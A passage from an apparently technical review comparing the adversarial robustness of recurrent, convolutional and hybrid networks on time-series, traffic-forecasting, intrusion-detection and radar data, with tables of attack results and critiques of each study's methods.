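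The experiment could have compared the two networks much more clearly without extra computation. A window that becomes "normal" after n steps has a minimal L∞ perturbation of at most 0.005n. Counting the successes after each step would therefore give a robustness curve for each network from ε = 0 to 0.5, including the windows where the attack failed.

### Network traffic at three budgets

Raj and colleagues (June 2026) tested several budgets on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million records of traffic between networked devices. Each record has 30 features, such as packet counts, packet lengths and the time between packets, and represents either normal traffic or one of 11 kinds of attack. The next table gives the accuracy and F1 of the two neural networks before the adversarial attack and at every budget.

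| Attack | ε | "CNN" accuracy | LSTM accuracy | "CNN" F1 | LSTM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 0.960 | 0.872 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 0.593 | 0.569 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 0.487 | 0.481 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 0.887 | 0.731 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 0.475 | 0.483 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 0.286 | 0.250 |

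The accuracy curves of these two networks cross, with the LSTM ahead at ε = 0.05 by 2.2 points under FGSM and 3.7 under PGD. These gaps are well above the sampling error, which is only about 0.1 point in each accuracy with 246,283 test records. Linear interpolation places the crossing near ε = 0.043 for both attacks. However, the experiment used a single random seed, so retraining the networks might move or remove the crossing.

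The "CNN" has slightly higher accuracy when averaged over the whole range of ε by the trapezoidal rule, 66% to 65% under FGSM and 54% to 52% under PGD. It also has the higher F1 score in five of the six attacked cases. At ε = 0.1 under PGD, the ranking means little because both networks are less accurate than a model that always predicts "port scan", the correct label for 35.8% of the test records.

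As noted earlier, the "CNN" is a stack of fully connected layers, here with batch normalisation and dropout, and the LSTM reads each record as a single time step. The LSTM therefore starts from an empty state, and its output reduces to

h = o ⊙ tanh(i ⊙ g),

where o and i are the output and input gates and g is the new content. This is an ordinary feed-forward layer with gated units. The experiment therefore compares two feed-forward networks and provides no evidence about convolution or recurrence over time.

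Size is also unlikely to explain the result. The LSTM has about 900,000 parameters and the "CNN" about 340,000, but with a single time step the LSTM's recurrent weights and forget gates have no effect. Only roughly 300,000 of its parameters affect the output, which is close to the number in the "CNN". The remaining differences include the type of unit, the batch normalisation and the amount of dropout. As in the chemical plant comparison, the network with more regularisation looked better against small perturbations.

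Raj and colleagues compute their "CLEVER" score by taking 100 records from a class and averaging the distances between all pairs. This is not the measure that Weng and colleagues proposed. The calculation does not use the trained model, so it would give the same value for both networks. It measures how spread out a class is, and a spread-out class can still lie close to a decision boundary.

The attack changed the features directly, so some of the altered records are impossible. The features include port numbers, timestamps and protocol codes, and a protocol code cannot shift by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Other features, such as the mean and maximum packet length, depend on each other. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that some perturbations may not correspond to real traffic. Excluding impossible inputs made a large difference for the CERN classifier and could here too.

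### Benchmark series and stronger attacks

*GENADA* (August 2026) gives a more useful comparison because it attacks both an LSTM and a residual convolutional network on real-world time series. Three datasets come from the UCR archive: PowerCons (household power use), GunPoint (hand movements) and Strawberry (food spectra). Each has two classes and 144 to 235 readings per series.

The new attack trains a separate network, the generator, to produce perturbations. Training the generator requires the target model's gradients, but using it does not. The table shows the share of test series whose predicted class changed. The last two columns show the best result among several generators.

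| Data | Target | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Generator, one step | Generator, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | Convolutional | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint | Convolutional | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry | Convolutional | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

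Under FGSM alone, the LSTM appears far less robust than the convolutional network on GunPoint and Strawberry, but the iterated attack reverses both rankings. On GunPoint, FGSM changed only 6.4% of the convolutional network's predictions, while the iterated attack, which takes ten smaller steps, changed 98.9%. The perturbation budget was large, between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data, and FGSM can overshoot at such budgets, as it did in Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' tests on engine-noise data.

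The convolutional network is more vulnerable than the LSTM on all three datasets when each network is judged by the most successful of the four attacks. The success rates are 89% for the convolutional network and 67% for the LSTM on PowerCons, 99% and 82% on GunPoint, and 97% and 87% on Strawberry. These gaps are too large to be explained by the size of the test sets, which contain 150 to 370 series. A Transformer tested in the same way reached 67%, 97% and 95%, so the LSTM was the least affected model on GunPoint and Strawberry and tied with the Transformer on PowerCons.

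The LSTM's lead may still be partly overstated. On PowerCons, the iterated attack changed only 11.3% of its predictions, compared with 36.1% for FGSM, which is a standard sign of a failing attack. The iterated generator then changed 67.4%, so the gradient steps had missed harmful perturbations. Even 67.4% is a minimum, since another attack may have changed some predictions that the generator did not. Counting a prediction as changed when any of the four attacks succeeds could raise the figure.

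The step size could be part of the problem. *GENADA* specifies only that each of the ten steps was between ε/10 and ε. With steps near ε/10, the attack may not use the whole budget, as in the studies by Mode and Hoque. More steps, random starts and a gradient-free attack on the LSTM would show how much of the gap remains.

The paper also gives the budget only as a range, does not specify which value applied to which model, and does not report the networks' clean accuracy beside these results. A changed prediction counts as a successful attack even if the original prediction was wrong. The results favour the LSTM at one large budget, but they do not show how robustness changes with the budget.

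### When a score also measures concealment

In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of classifier on six UCR datasets: a convolutional ResCNN, a recurrent network with attention, the state-space model S4 and the Transformer PatchTST. They wanted to build attacks that are hard to detect, so they also trained a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish altered series from originals.

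Their main score combines two quantities. Efficiency E is 1 minus the classifier's F1 score under attack, and concealability C is 1 minus the discriminator's. The final score is their harmonic mean:

S = 2CE / (C + E).

An attack that fools the classifier almost every time but is easy to detect (E = 0.9, C = 0.1) scores 0.18, the same as an attack that hardly affects the classifier but escapes detection (E = 0.1, C = 0.9). A low score therefore does not show that the classifier is robust.

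For example, the ordinary iterated attack scored 0.0 against the recurrent network on Strawberry, while a version also designed to fool the discriminator scored 0.943. Both parts of the score must be at least 0.89 to produce 0.943, so the classifier was easy to fool. The ordinary attack most likely scored zero because the discriminator detected it.

The second version of the attack averaged 0.92 against the convolutional network, 0.84 against PatchTST, 0.75 against S4 and 0.64 against the recurrent network across the six datasets. The convolutional network looks most vulnerable, but the discriminator always had the same architecture as the classifier. The recurrent network's low average could therefore mean either that it resisted the attack or that recurrent discriminators are good at detecting it.

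The attacks also differed in strength across datasets and models. Sokerin and colleagues searched over several settings for each dataset and model, and kept the combination and iteration with the best final score. Their iterated FGSM has no clipping, so forty steps can move a reading by up to 0.2 at the smallest step size (0.005) and up to 2.0 at the largest (0.05). The search is a reasonable way to find the best concealed attack on each model, but its results can't be used to rank the models at a fixed ε.

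### Activity recognition and control of single sensors

In activity recognition, an attack's success can depend heavily on which sensor the attacker controls. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used MHealth, a dataset of 12 activities recorded by eight groups of sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle. Each attack could change the data from only one group and had to make the model predict a specific wrong activity.

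The attack combined PGD with the Carlini-Wagner method and succeeded in 96.46% of cases overall. Its success rate reached 99.83% on accelerometers, and ranged from 96.67% to 99.00% on gyroscopes and from 91.00% to 95.50% on magnetometers. High-motion activities were always vulnerable, while the success rate for sedentary activities ranged from 66% to 100%, depending on the sensor. Perturbations made for one sensor worked on another only 28% to 42% of the time.

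The paper lists a large perturbation budget of ε = 0.6 for the combined attack but ε = 0.2 for the PGD attack it outperformed, so the extra success may come from the larger perturbation as much as from the better method. The success rates are also so close to 100% that it is hard to distinguish one model from another.

If a recurrent and a convolutional network rely on different sensors, their robustness ranking could change with the sensor under attack. Attacking all channels at once would hide any such change. In the one direct comparison on radar recordings of activities, *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021) found no significant difference in robustness between a CNN-LSTM and two fully convolutional networks.

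### Detectors that predict or reconstruct

Many anomaly detectors learn only from normal data and give each new observation a score. A predictor forecasts the next observation and uses the forecast error as the score. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs a window of observations and uses the reconstruction error. Both raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold θ.

For a predictor, the size of the change needed to evade detection follows from this rule. Let x be the newest observation and x̂ the forecast, which depends only on earlier observations. Suppose the score is the L2 distance s = ‖x − x̂‖ and the attacker can change only x. The smallest change that avoids an alarm moves x straight towards x̂ by s − θ. To cause a false alarm from a normal observation, the attacker moves x away from x̂ by just over θ − s.

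When a detector flags observations whose anomaly score exceeds a threshold θ, lowering θ makes evasion harder and false alarms easier to provoke. Suppose an abnormal observation scores 5 and a normal one scores 1. With θ = 3, both attacks must change the score by about 2. With θ = 2, evasion must change it by about 3, while provoking a false alarm takes a change of only about 1. Two architectures could rank in opposite orders for these attacks simply because their thresholds differ. A fair comparison should set the thresholds to give equal false-alarm rates on clean data and report both kinds of attack.

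*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) studied evasion on the CAN bus, the shared line that also carries the data in the turbofan scenario. The detectors were an LSTM autoencoder (CANdito), two LSTM predictors, two GRU predictors and a simple feed-forward autoencoder. The recurrent models read windows of 40 messages. The attacker could alter only the injected malicious messages, and the attack rounded every value to fit the message format.

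White-box attacks reduced detection by up to 60%. Attackers without access to the model had to compute perturbations on a substitute. They reduced detection by up to 39% with the original training data and by up to 43% with separate data from the same vehicle. In some of these cases, the perturbation made the malicious messages easier to detect.

The autoencoders resisted attacks better than the predictors, even though one of them, CANdito, is recurrent like the predictors. The calculation above suggests this is because a predictor gives the attacker a fixed target for the newest message, while an autoencoder's reconstruction moves whenever the attacker changes the window. A convolutional predictor would also give the attacker a fixed target, so whether a detector predicts or reconstructs may matter more than whether it is recurrent.

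CANdito was also the most complex of the models and the most accurate on several attacks. When a malicious signal drifted gradually to a false value, CANdito detected 78% of the messages before any evasion, compared with 62% to 63% for the four predictors. Its precision on this attack was also higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.29 to 0.35. The test included no convolutional detector, so its results cannot be used to rank recurrent against convolutional models.

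*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) tested attacks on three detectors at ε = 0.1 on standardised data, and the main result was false alarms. MSCRED and CLMPPCA combine convolution with recurrence, while MTAD-GAT uses attention over a graph of the sensors. The table shows F1 scores for white-box attacks and, in brackets, for perturbations computed on a simpler substitute model.

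| Detector | Data | Before attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED | Simulated | 0.890 | 0.493 (0.671) | 0.492 (0.655) |
| MTAD-GAT | Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.719 (0.751) | 0.687 (0.727) |
| MTAD-GAT | Soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.804 (0.847) | 0.775 (0.815) |
| MTAD-GAT | Server machines | 0.999 | 0.803 (0.852) | 0.665 (0.749) |

MSCRED's performance fell the most, but it was tested on different data from MTAD-GAT, so the table does not show that either design is weaker. MSCRED's F1 scores are also hard to interpret. Tariq and colleagues write that white-box attacks pushed every anomaly score above the threshold, so MSCRED flagged everything. Its recall should then be 1, because no anomaly is missed, but the reported recall is 0.5.

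The third detector, CLMPPCA, monitored the Korean satellite KOMPSAT-5. White-box PGD multiplied the detector's prediction error by 5 to 42 across the satellite's ten subsystems. The error always exceeded the threshold, so the detector flagged all the data as anomalous. Perturbations computed instead on a simple network with convolutional and LSTM layers still multiplied the error by 2 to 26. The detector's developers reproduced the results on the deployed system and took it offline while they looked for a defence.

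## Spatiotemporal data and models that combine convolution with recurrence

Many systems record values across a grid or network at each time step. Radars produce sequences of frames, weather services produce sequences of maps, and road authorities record the speed at every detector every five minutes. Engineers often process such data with hybrid models that use convolution to combine values across space and recurrence to combine them over time. If recurrence itself changed a network's robustness, a hybrid should differ in robustness from a purely convolutional model of the same data. In the studies so far, two convolutional designs often differ as much from each other as convolutional designs do from hybrids.

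### How the models handle space and time

A 3D convolutional network treats time as an additional axis. Bragg et al. (2025), in *Robust DDoS-Attack Classification with 3D CNNs Against Adversarial Methods*, describe its filter as sliding over height, width and depth, where depth can represent time. A filter covering 3 × 3 points in three consecutive frames has 27 weights per input channel, compared with nine for a single frame. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) notes that such networks are hard to train because they have many parameters.

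A CNN-LSTM applies the same two-dimensional convolutional network to each frame, then passes the resulting sequence of feature vectors to an LSTM. A ConvLSTM merges convolution and recurrence by replacing the matrix multiplications inside the LSTM's gates with convolutions. Its hidden state is therefore a grid, and each cell of that grid depends on nearby cells at the previous time step.

Road detectors do not lie on a regular grid, so traffic models use graph convolution, which combines each detector's values with those of its neighbours along the road network. DCRNN, a widely used traffic forecaster, puts graph convolutions inside a GRU, much as a ConvLSTM puts ordinary convolutions inside an LSTM. STGCN and Graph WaveNet use graph convolution across space and ordinary convolution along time, with no recurrence.

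### One altered frame

If an attacker changes only frame 20 of a 50-frame recording, a CNN-LSTM's feature vector for that frame changes, and so does every LSTM state from then on. If the memory keeps 90% of a change at each step, about 4% of it remains at frame 50. The same change to the last frame would affect the final state in full.

In a 3D convolutional network with four layers of three-frame filters, changing frame 20 affects nine positions along the time axis, from 16 to 24. If the network then averages over all 50 positions, the change affects 18% of the averaged values. Changing frame 40 would affect just as many, so the timing of the change matters much less.

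The two designs also spread a change across space differently. With 3 × 3 filters, a ConvLSTM can carry a change one grid cell further at each time step, or up to 30 cells between frames 20 and 50. *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves that with L graph layers, a perturbation affects only forecasts for detectors within L links of the altered one. In the paper's tests, most of the effect stayed within two links. The proof covers a stack of graph layers, but in DCRNN the graph convolution also acts on the hidden state, so each time step can carry the change further.

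### Budgets for sensors and frames

An attacker who can reach every detector in a city is implausible, so traffic studies limit the number of altered sensors as well as the size of each change. Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, allow changes to at most η sensors, each within a budget ε. They prove that the resulting change in a graph network's last layer has an L2 norm of at most

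(λβC)ᴸ · ε√η,

where λ limits the weights, β is the steepest slope of the activation function, C is the largest number of neighbours and L is the number of layers. Like the product of layer gains for ordinary convolution, this bound is usually far too loose to predict the damage.

METR-LA, a dataset from Los Angeles, has 207 detectors, and models typically read 12 time steps, or 2,484 values. Changing all of them by ε gives an L2 norm of about 50ε. Changing five detectors at all 12 time steps gives 7.7ε, and changing every detector at one time step gives 14.4ε. Results at the same ε are therefore not comparable unless the attacker controls the same detectors and time steps.

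Altering the readings of one well-chosen sensor can substantially raise forecast error across a network. In *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) altered the readings of one of 200 Californian traffic detectors by up to 15 km/h. This raised the network-wide percentage error of three forecasting models by 15% to 17% of its original value, about as much as an FGSM attack that changed every detector's readings by 2 km/h. Random noise of the same scale on the same detector raised the error by only about 2%. Attacking the detector with the most neighbours raised it by about 5%, so finding the most damaging detector required a search.

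Both attacks had to work without data on future traffic. Using the model's own forecast as the true value gives a zero gradient, so the 2022 attack adds a small random offset to that forecast. The single-sensor attack instead pushes the forecast towards the opposite of current conditions. If traffic is moving freely, for example, the target is the lowest speed in the data.

Readings from neighbouring sensors can reveal that one has been altered. For example, if a line of detectors all report the same speed, we can compare each reading with the average of the two beside it.

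| Change made by the attacker | Largest disagreement with neighbours |
|---|---|
| One detector lowered by 10 mph | 10 mph |
| Five in a row lowered by 10 mph | 5 mph |
| The same five, plus one on each side lowered by 5 mph | 2.5 mph |

An attacker who controls a connected stretch of road can hide a large change by tapering it at the ends. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, uses this idea in an attack that doesn't limit the size of a change but penalises disagreement with neighbours and abrupt changes over time, so that the result resembles real congestion.

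In one San Francisco Bay Area example, this attack lowered the readings on a five-detector stretch from 68.7 to 58.6 mph. The undefended model's forecast fell to 31 mph, while the true speed was 68.1 mph. A detection network trained to spot inconsistencies still flagged the stretch, because the readings were well below what traffic upstream and downstream implied and were too smooth over time. Across the tests, it flagged 62% to 100% of attacks and none of the slowest quarter of genuine traffic.

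### Radar recordings of gestures

*Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, a 2021 radar study, provides the most direct comparison of a hybrid with convolutional models. Nine people made six hand gestures, such as swiping left, in front of a low-power radar. Each of the 2,347 recordings became 50 frames of 80 × 126 values, showing the distance and speed of whatever was in view. The attacks had to make the model predict a particular wrong gesture, with one second of computation per recording.

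The table gives white-box results for a small 3D-CNN, a larger 3D network called ResNeXt, and a CNN-LSTM. The norms are medians.

| | 3D-CNN | 3D ResNeXt | CNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.65 million | 8.1 million | 17.8 million |
| Test accuracy before attack | 74% | 72% | 67% |
| BIM: success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM: L2 norm | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Carlini-Wagner: success | 97% | 99% | 84% |
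| Carlini-Wagner: L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The researchers found no significant difference in robustness. BIM's success rate was 100% against every model, and the median L∞ norm was about one grey level in every case, the smallest change the stored frames allow, so neither measure distinguishes the models. Measured by L2 norm, however, BIM's perturbations were about three times as large for the 3D-CNN as for the CNN-LSTM, and four times as large as for the ResNeXt. Recurrence does not easily explain these differences, because the widest gap is between the two convolutional models, with the hybrid in between.

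All these perturbations were tiny. Changing every value in a recording by one grey level would give an L2 norm of 2.8. A norm of 0.26 is equivalent to changing fewer than 1% of the values by one level.

The CNN-LSTM looked harder to attack in some tests, probably because it was slow. The lowest attack success rate was 13%, for BIM in a transfer test between two CNN-LSTMs trained on different people. The researchers attribute this to the one-second limit, since gradients take longer to compute for a larger model. A second attack helps to check this explanation because it used a pattern that an attacker could prepare in advance. Most gestures lasted fewer than 50 frames, so the researchers had filled the remainder with a standard background frame, and this attack altered only that padding.

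| Computed on → applied to | BIM success | BIM L2 norm | Padding attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-CNN → 3D-CNN, other people | 79% | 2.27 | 68% |
| ResNeXt → ResNeXt, other people | 35% | 0.24 | 51% |
| CNN-LSTM → CNN-LSTM, other people | 13% | 0.32 | 73% |
| 3D-CNN → ResNeXt, same people | 35% | 2.24 | 48% |
| ResNeXt → 3D-CNN, same people | 28% | 0.24 | 28% |
| 3D-CNN → CNN-LSTM, same people | 35% | 1.96 | 57% |
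| ResNeXt → CNN-LSTM, same people | 38% | 0.28 | 63% |

The results support the researchers' explanation. In one second, the fast 3D-CNN produced perturbations with norms of about 2, compared with about 0.3 for the slower models. When the attacker could prepare the pattern beforehand, transfer between CNN-LSTMs rose from 13% to 73%, the highest rate in the column. Perturbations from both convolutional models also fooled the CNN-LSTM about as often as those from the 3D-CNN fooled the ResNeXt. This agrees with the forecasting results, where attacks transferred readily between convolutional and recurrent models.

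The padding attack also tests whether an LSTM is most sensitive to the latest frames, since the padding comes after the gesture. White-box attacks succeeded 78% of the time against the CNN-LSTM, compared with 84% against the 3D-CNN and 74% against the ResNeXt. The CNN-LSTM also required a larger perturbation, with a median norm of 4.47 compared with 3.34 and 3.07 for the other two. The LSTM may have learned to ignore padding, which carries no information about the gesture. When the Carlini-Wagner attack could alter any frame, it mostly changed the frames that mattered most for the prediction and made little change to the padding.

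There is little other evidence on hybrids. The seven forecasters that Galib and Bashyal tested included a CNN-LSTM and a ConvLSTM, but the models cannot be ranked because their budgets were unequal. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) found C3D, a 3D convolutional network, more robust than the other video classifiers it attacked. This result is a reason to study 3D filters further, but it does not isolate the effect of recurrence.

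### Traffic forecasts

In traffic forecasting, the recurrent hybrid DCRNN looks weaker than its convolutional rivals, at least on the attacked stretch of road. Zhang tested five forecasters on three datasets, attacking five connected detectors each time. The table shows the mean absolute error on those detectors before the attack, under 30-step PGD with ε = 0.5, and under the attack that imitates congestion. Errors are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4.

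| Model | How it handles time | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | PeMS-D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | Convolution | 4.0 / 8.8 / 30.5 | 1.9 / 6.1 / 41.1 | 6.2 / 28.4 / 61.5 |
| STGCN | Convolution | 5.9 / 27.0 / 29.7 | 2.1 / 8.2 / 47.3 | 7.1 / 90.5 / 64.8 |
| DCRNN | Recurrence | 3.8 / 26.4 / 41.2 | 2.0 / 29.0 / 56.5 | 6.2 / 152.7 / 102.5 |
| STTN | Attention | 4.7 / 10.3 / 29.3 | 2.1 / 5.5 / 40.2 | 6.5 / 35.6 / 36.9 |
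| STAGGCN | Attention | 6.5 / 14.4 / 105.0 | 2.1 / 6.7 / 76.4 | 6.3 / 85.1 / 137.2 |

DCRNN had a larger error than both convolutional models in five of the six comparisons under attack, and in the sixth it matched STGCN. In most of the forecasting studies described earlier, by contrast, the convolutional network did worse. On PEMS-BAY, the models had nearly equal errors on clean data, unlike those in many of the earlier studies, but DCRNN's error under PGD was more than three times as large as STGCN's.

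One possible cause is that DCRNN feeds each predicted time step back in to produce the next, so an early error can grow, as in the state-space forecaster with an unstable decoder. Comparing how much error the attack adds at the first and last forecast steps would test this.

Factors other than recurrence also affect robustness. Under PGD on METR-LA, STGCN's error was three times that of Graph WaveNet, although both use convolution. The ranking also depends on the attack. STAGGCN was much less affected than DCRNN by PGD but had the largest error of all under the congestion attack. Its error of 105 mph on METR-LA probably means that it predicted negative speeds, since the attack pushes forecasts down. If so, a simple range check would catch the worst of these failures.

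Earlier studies found smaller differences. In the 2021 single-sensor test, the error rose by 16.7% for DCRNN, 15.5% for Graph WaveNet and 15.2% for STGCN. When FGSM changed every detector's reading by 3 km/h, DCRNN was the least affected at 24.4% and STGCN the most at 27.3%. Zhu and colleagues found that the convolutional ST-GCN and the GRU-based T-GCN were both more robust than A3T-GCN, which adds attention to a GRU. They suggest that attention strengthens the links between detectors and so helps an attack spread.

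The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2021 single-sensor study averaged error over the whole network, which hides local failures. If PGD raises DCRNN's error on five of METR-LA's 207 detectors from 3.8 to 26.4 mph and affects no others, the network average rises by only about 0.5 mph. Someone choosing a route along that stretch would care about the local error.

Models without recurrence can also differ widely on a network-wide measure. In the 2022 study, which altered readings from 10% of the PEMS-BAY detectors by up to half the range of the data, the strongest attack multiplied the average error by 2.2 for ASTGCN, 3.1 for Graph WaveNet, 3.6 for STGCN and 7.5 for MTGNN. Since these four non-recurrent models vary this much, a single recurrent model such as DCRNN cannot represent all recurrent models.

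There seems to be no equally direct comparison for power grids or air quality. The German wind-power study described earlier gave its two models different inputs.

### Repeated refinement is not recurrence over time

Some networks are recurrent in a different sense, because they process the same input several times. RAFT, which estimates how each point in an image moves between two frames, starts with a rough estimate and improves it by repeatedly applying the same update. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more rounds of refinement make RAFT more robust. A small decoder used RAFT's output to predict whether an approaching object would hit the viewer. The attacker could change the pattern on the object's surface, so the perturbation moved and grew with the object.

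The table shows accuracy averaged over a range of budgets. hexRAFT is a version of RAFT retrained on the coarse, hexagonal images that the study's fly model receives.

| Network | Rounds | PGD, L2 | PGD, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 1 | 0.625 | 0.674 |
| RAFT | 6 | 0.657 | 0.703 |
| RAFT | 12 | 0.766 | 0.793 |
| hexRAFT | 1 | 0.531 | 0.631 |
| hexRAFT | 6 | 0.516 | 0.651 |
| hexRAFT | 12 | 0.524 | 0.632 |

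Twelve rounds of refinement made RAFT more robust to white-box attacks, but refinement had no consistent effect in hexRAFT. Refinement also made no difference under transferred or gradient-free attacks. With 12 rounds, perturbations transferred from other networks lowered the average L∞ accuracy to 0.741, below the 0.793 under white-box PGD. This is a warning sign of gradient masking described earlier, since a white-box attacker could have used the same perturbations. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from a longer chain of gradients that is harder to attack. Using the lower accuracy for 12 rounds reduces the advantage over six rounds from 0.09 to at most about 0.04.

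Even a real gain would not carry over to an LSTM that reads a sensor window. The one-number recurrence from earlier shows the difference. Over time, it computes hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + 0.1xₜ, with a new reading at each step that the attacker can change separately. In refinement, x stays the same:

hₖ₊₁ = 0.9hₖ + 0.1x.

Starting from zero, the state reaches 0.1x after one round, 0.47x after six and 0.72x after 12. A perturbation of x grows by the same factor as the true signal, so extra rounds do not change their relative size. In a linear model, refinement therefore cannot improve robustness in this sense, and any benefit in RAFT must come from its nonlinear updates. Extra time steps, unlike extra rounds, give the model new evidence and the attacker new values to alter.

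The same study also includes networks that carry a state from frame to frame. FlyNet takes its wiring from a map of a fruit fly's visual system. A second network, CTRNN, has the same dynamics but learns convolutional connections between neighbouring points, so it combines convolution with recurrence.

| Network | Input or memory | PGD, L2 | PGD, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2 frames | 0.385 | 0.592 |
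| Convolutional | 10 frames | 0.448 | 0.605 |
| FlyNet | State carried over time | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| CTRNN | State carried over time | 0.537 | 0.658 |

CTRNN was more robust than both convolutional networks, but FlyNet was slightly less robust than either. Garcia-Duran and colleagues trained only one network of each design, so retraining might change the order.

FlyNet's average accuracy was at least 0.87 under every ordinary disturbance tested, including flicker, camera shake and random noise. Its state averages over time, which cancels changes that vary from frame to frame. An adversarial surface pattern stays on the object throughout, so averaging does not remove it. The successful patterns reversed the correlation between the brightness of one point and that of its neighbour a moment later, which flies use to detect motion. Optimising a pattern to reverse this correlation, without using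 the network, lowered FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision to about 0.3 for objects on a collision course.

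## Continuous streams, overlapping windows and carried memory

Most of the experiments described so far attack one recorded window at a time, but a deployed model reads a continuous stream. How many outputs an altered reading can affect depends on whether the model starts fresh for each output or carries its state forward.

### Sliding windows and carried state

In a sliding-window deployment, the model receives the latest W readings, gives an output, and then receives the window that starts one reading later. An altered reading appears in W successive windows and can corrupt up to W outputs, but has no effect after that. This is true of any convolutional network used this way, and of an LSTM whose state resets to zero before each window.

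The alternative is to keep the LSTM's state between outputs and feed it only the newest reading. This reduces the computation from W steps per output to one, but there is no longer a fixed point after which an old reading stops affecting the output.

How much this matters depends on how fast the state decays. In the one-number recurrence with a = 0.9, raising a reading by ε shifts the output by only about 0.0006ε by the time that reading is about to leave a 50-reading window, so resetting the state makes almost no difference. With a = 1.02, the shift at that point is 0.26ε. Resetting the state removes the shift one step later, but if the state is carried, the shift grows to about 5.2ε after 200 readings. A network that unstable would probably drift on clean data too, and its engineers would notice, so slow decay is the more realistic problem. If an LSTM's forget gate stays at 0.999, half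 of a change to the cell state remains after 693 readings, or more than 11 minutes for a sensor read once a second.

### Attacking a stream as it arrives

An attacker who alters live data can't revise past readings and hasn't seen future ones. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes this restriction for models with streaming input, and *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that FGSM needs the complete sequence before it can calculate anything.

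*Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (Joe, Shin and Hamm, 2022) covers attacks on LSTMs that carry their state forward and give an output at every step. The tasks included predicting a hospital patient's risk of death each hour and identifying a person from accelerometer readings. The attacker tried to make the model produce a chosen series of outputs. At each step, the attacker changed only the current reading, but this also affected every later output through the hidden state.

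The study compared four attackers that choose the change in different ways. A greedy attacker considers only the current output. A clairvoyant attacker knows the whole future, which is impossible in practice but gives a reference point. A predictive attacker trains a second recurrent network to forecast the coming readings and plans against the forecast. A fourth attacker plans against randomly chosen past readings instead of a forecast.

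At the largest budgets tested, the predictive attack succeeded 98% as often as the clairvoyant one on average, and 1.38 times as often as the greedy one. An attack that planned with random readings still succeeded 93% as often as the predictive one. Most of the gain over the greedy attack therefore came from accounting for the model's memory, and accurate forecasts added little.

| Task | ε | Greedy | Predictive | Predictive, forecasts degraded with noise |
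|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death | 0.15 | 52% | 85% | 80% |
| Identifying a person | 0.30 | 28% | 34% | 25% |

Poor forecasts can still hurt. On the accelerometer data, planning with degraded forecasts did worse than not planning.

Joe and colleagues also designed an attack that aims to keep the outputs correct for the first three quarters of a sequence and cause errors only in the last quarter. Errors rose mainly in that last quarter, so a monitor that checks only outputs may detect little wrong while the attacker is already altering readings. The attacks ran fast enough to keep up with the data on the slower tasks. The hospital attack, for example, needed about 0.03 seconds per step, and the readings came once an hour.

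The experiments used sequences of at most 50 steps, and the study did not test a sliding-window model for comparison. Planning ahead should help an attacker against such a model too, because the current reading will also appear in the next W − 1 windows.

### One value for each reading

When windows of 96 readings advance one reading at a time, each reading appears in up to 96 windows. An attack that treats every window separately can give that reading 96 different false values, but someone who has compromised a sensor or a data bus can send only one. Only an attacker who sits between the stored data and the model, and can rewrite each window just before the model reads it, can make the separate changes.

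Su and colleagues (February 2026) point out that earlier attacks on forecasters, including those by Mode and Hoque and by Heinrich and colleagues, treated each window separately. Their own constraint allows each reading to be changed once, by at most 10%, and every window that contains the reading must use the same changed value. They tested it on the recurrent SegRNN, the convolutional TimesNet, iTransformer and FreTS, a forecaster built from fully connected layers. None of the four carries memory from one window to the next, even though SegRNN is recurrent.

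To find a shared perturbation, the attack adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain the reading:

gₜ = Σᵢ ∂Jᵢ/∂xₜ, over all windows i that include time t.

It then moves the reading according to the sign of this sum, with some momentum from earlier steps. For the older attacks, the researchers calculated a perturbation for each window as usual, then picked one of the resulting values at random for each reading. The next table shows how much each attack raised TimesNet's mean squared error on road-traffic data. ATSG is a version of FGSM that uses the absolute error, and ADJM pushes each forecast either up or down.

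| Attack | Separate changes in each window | One change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
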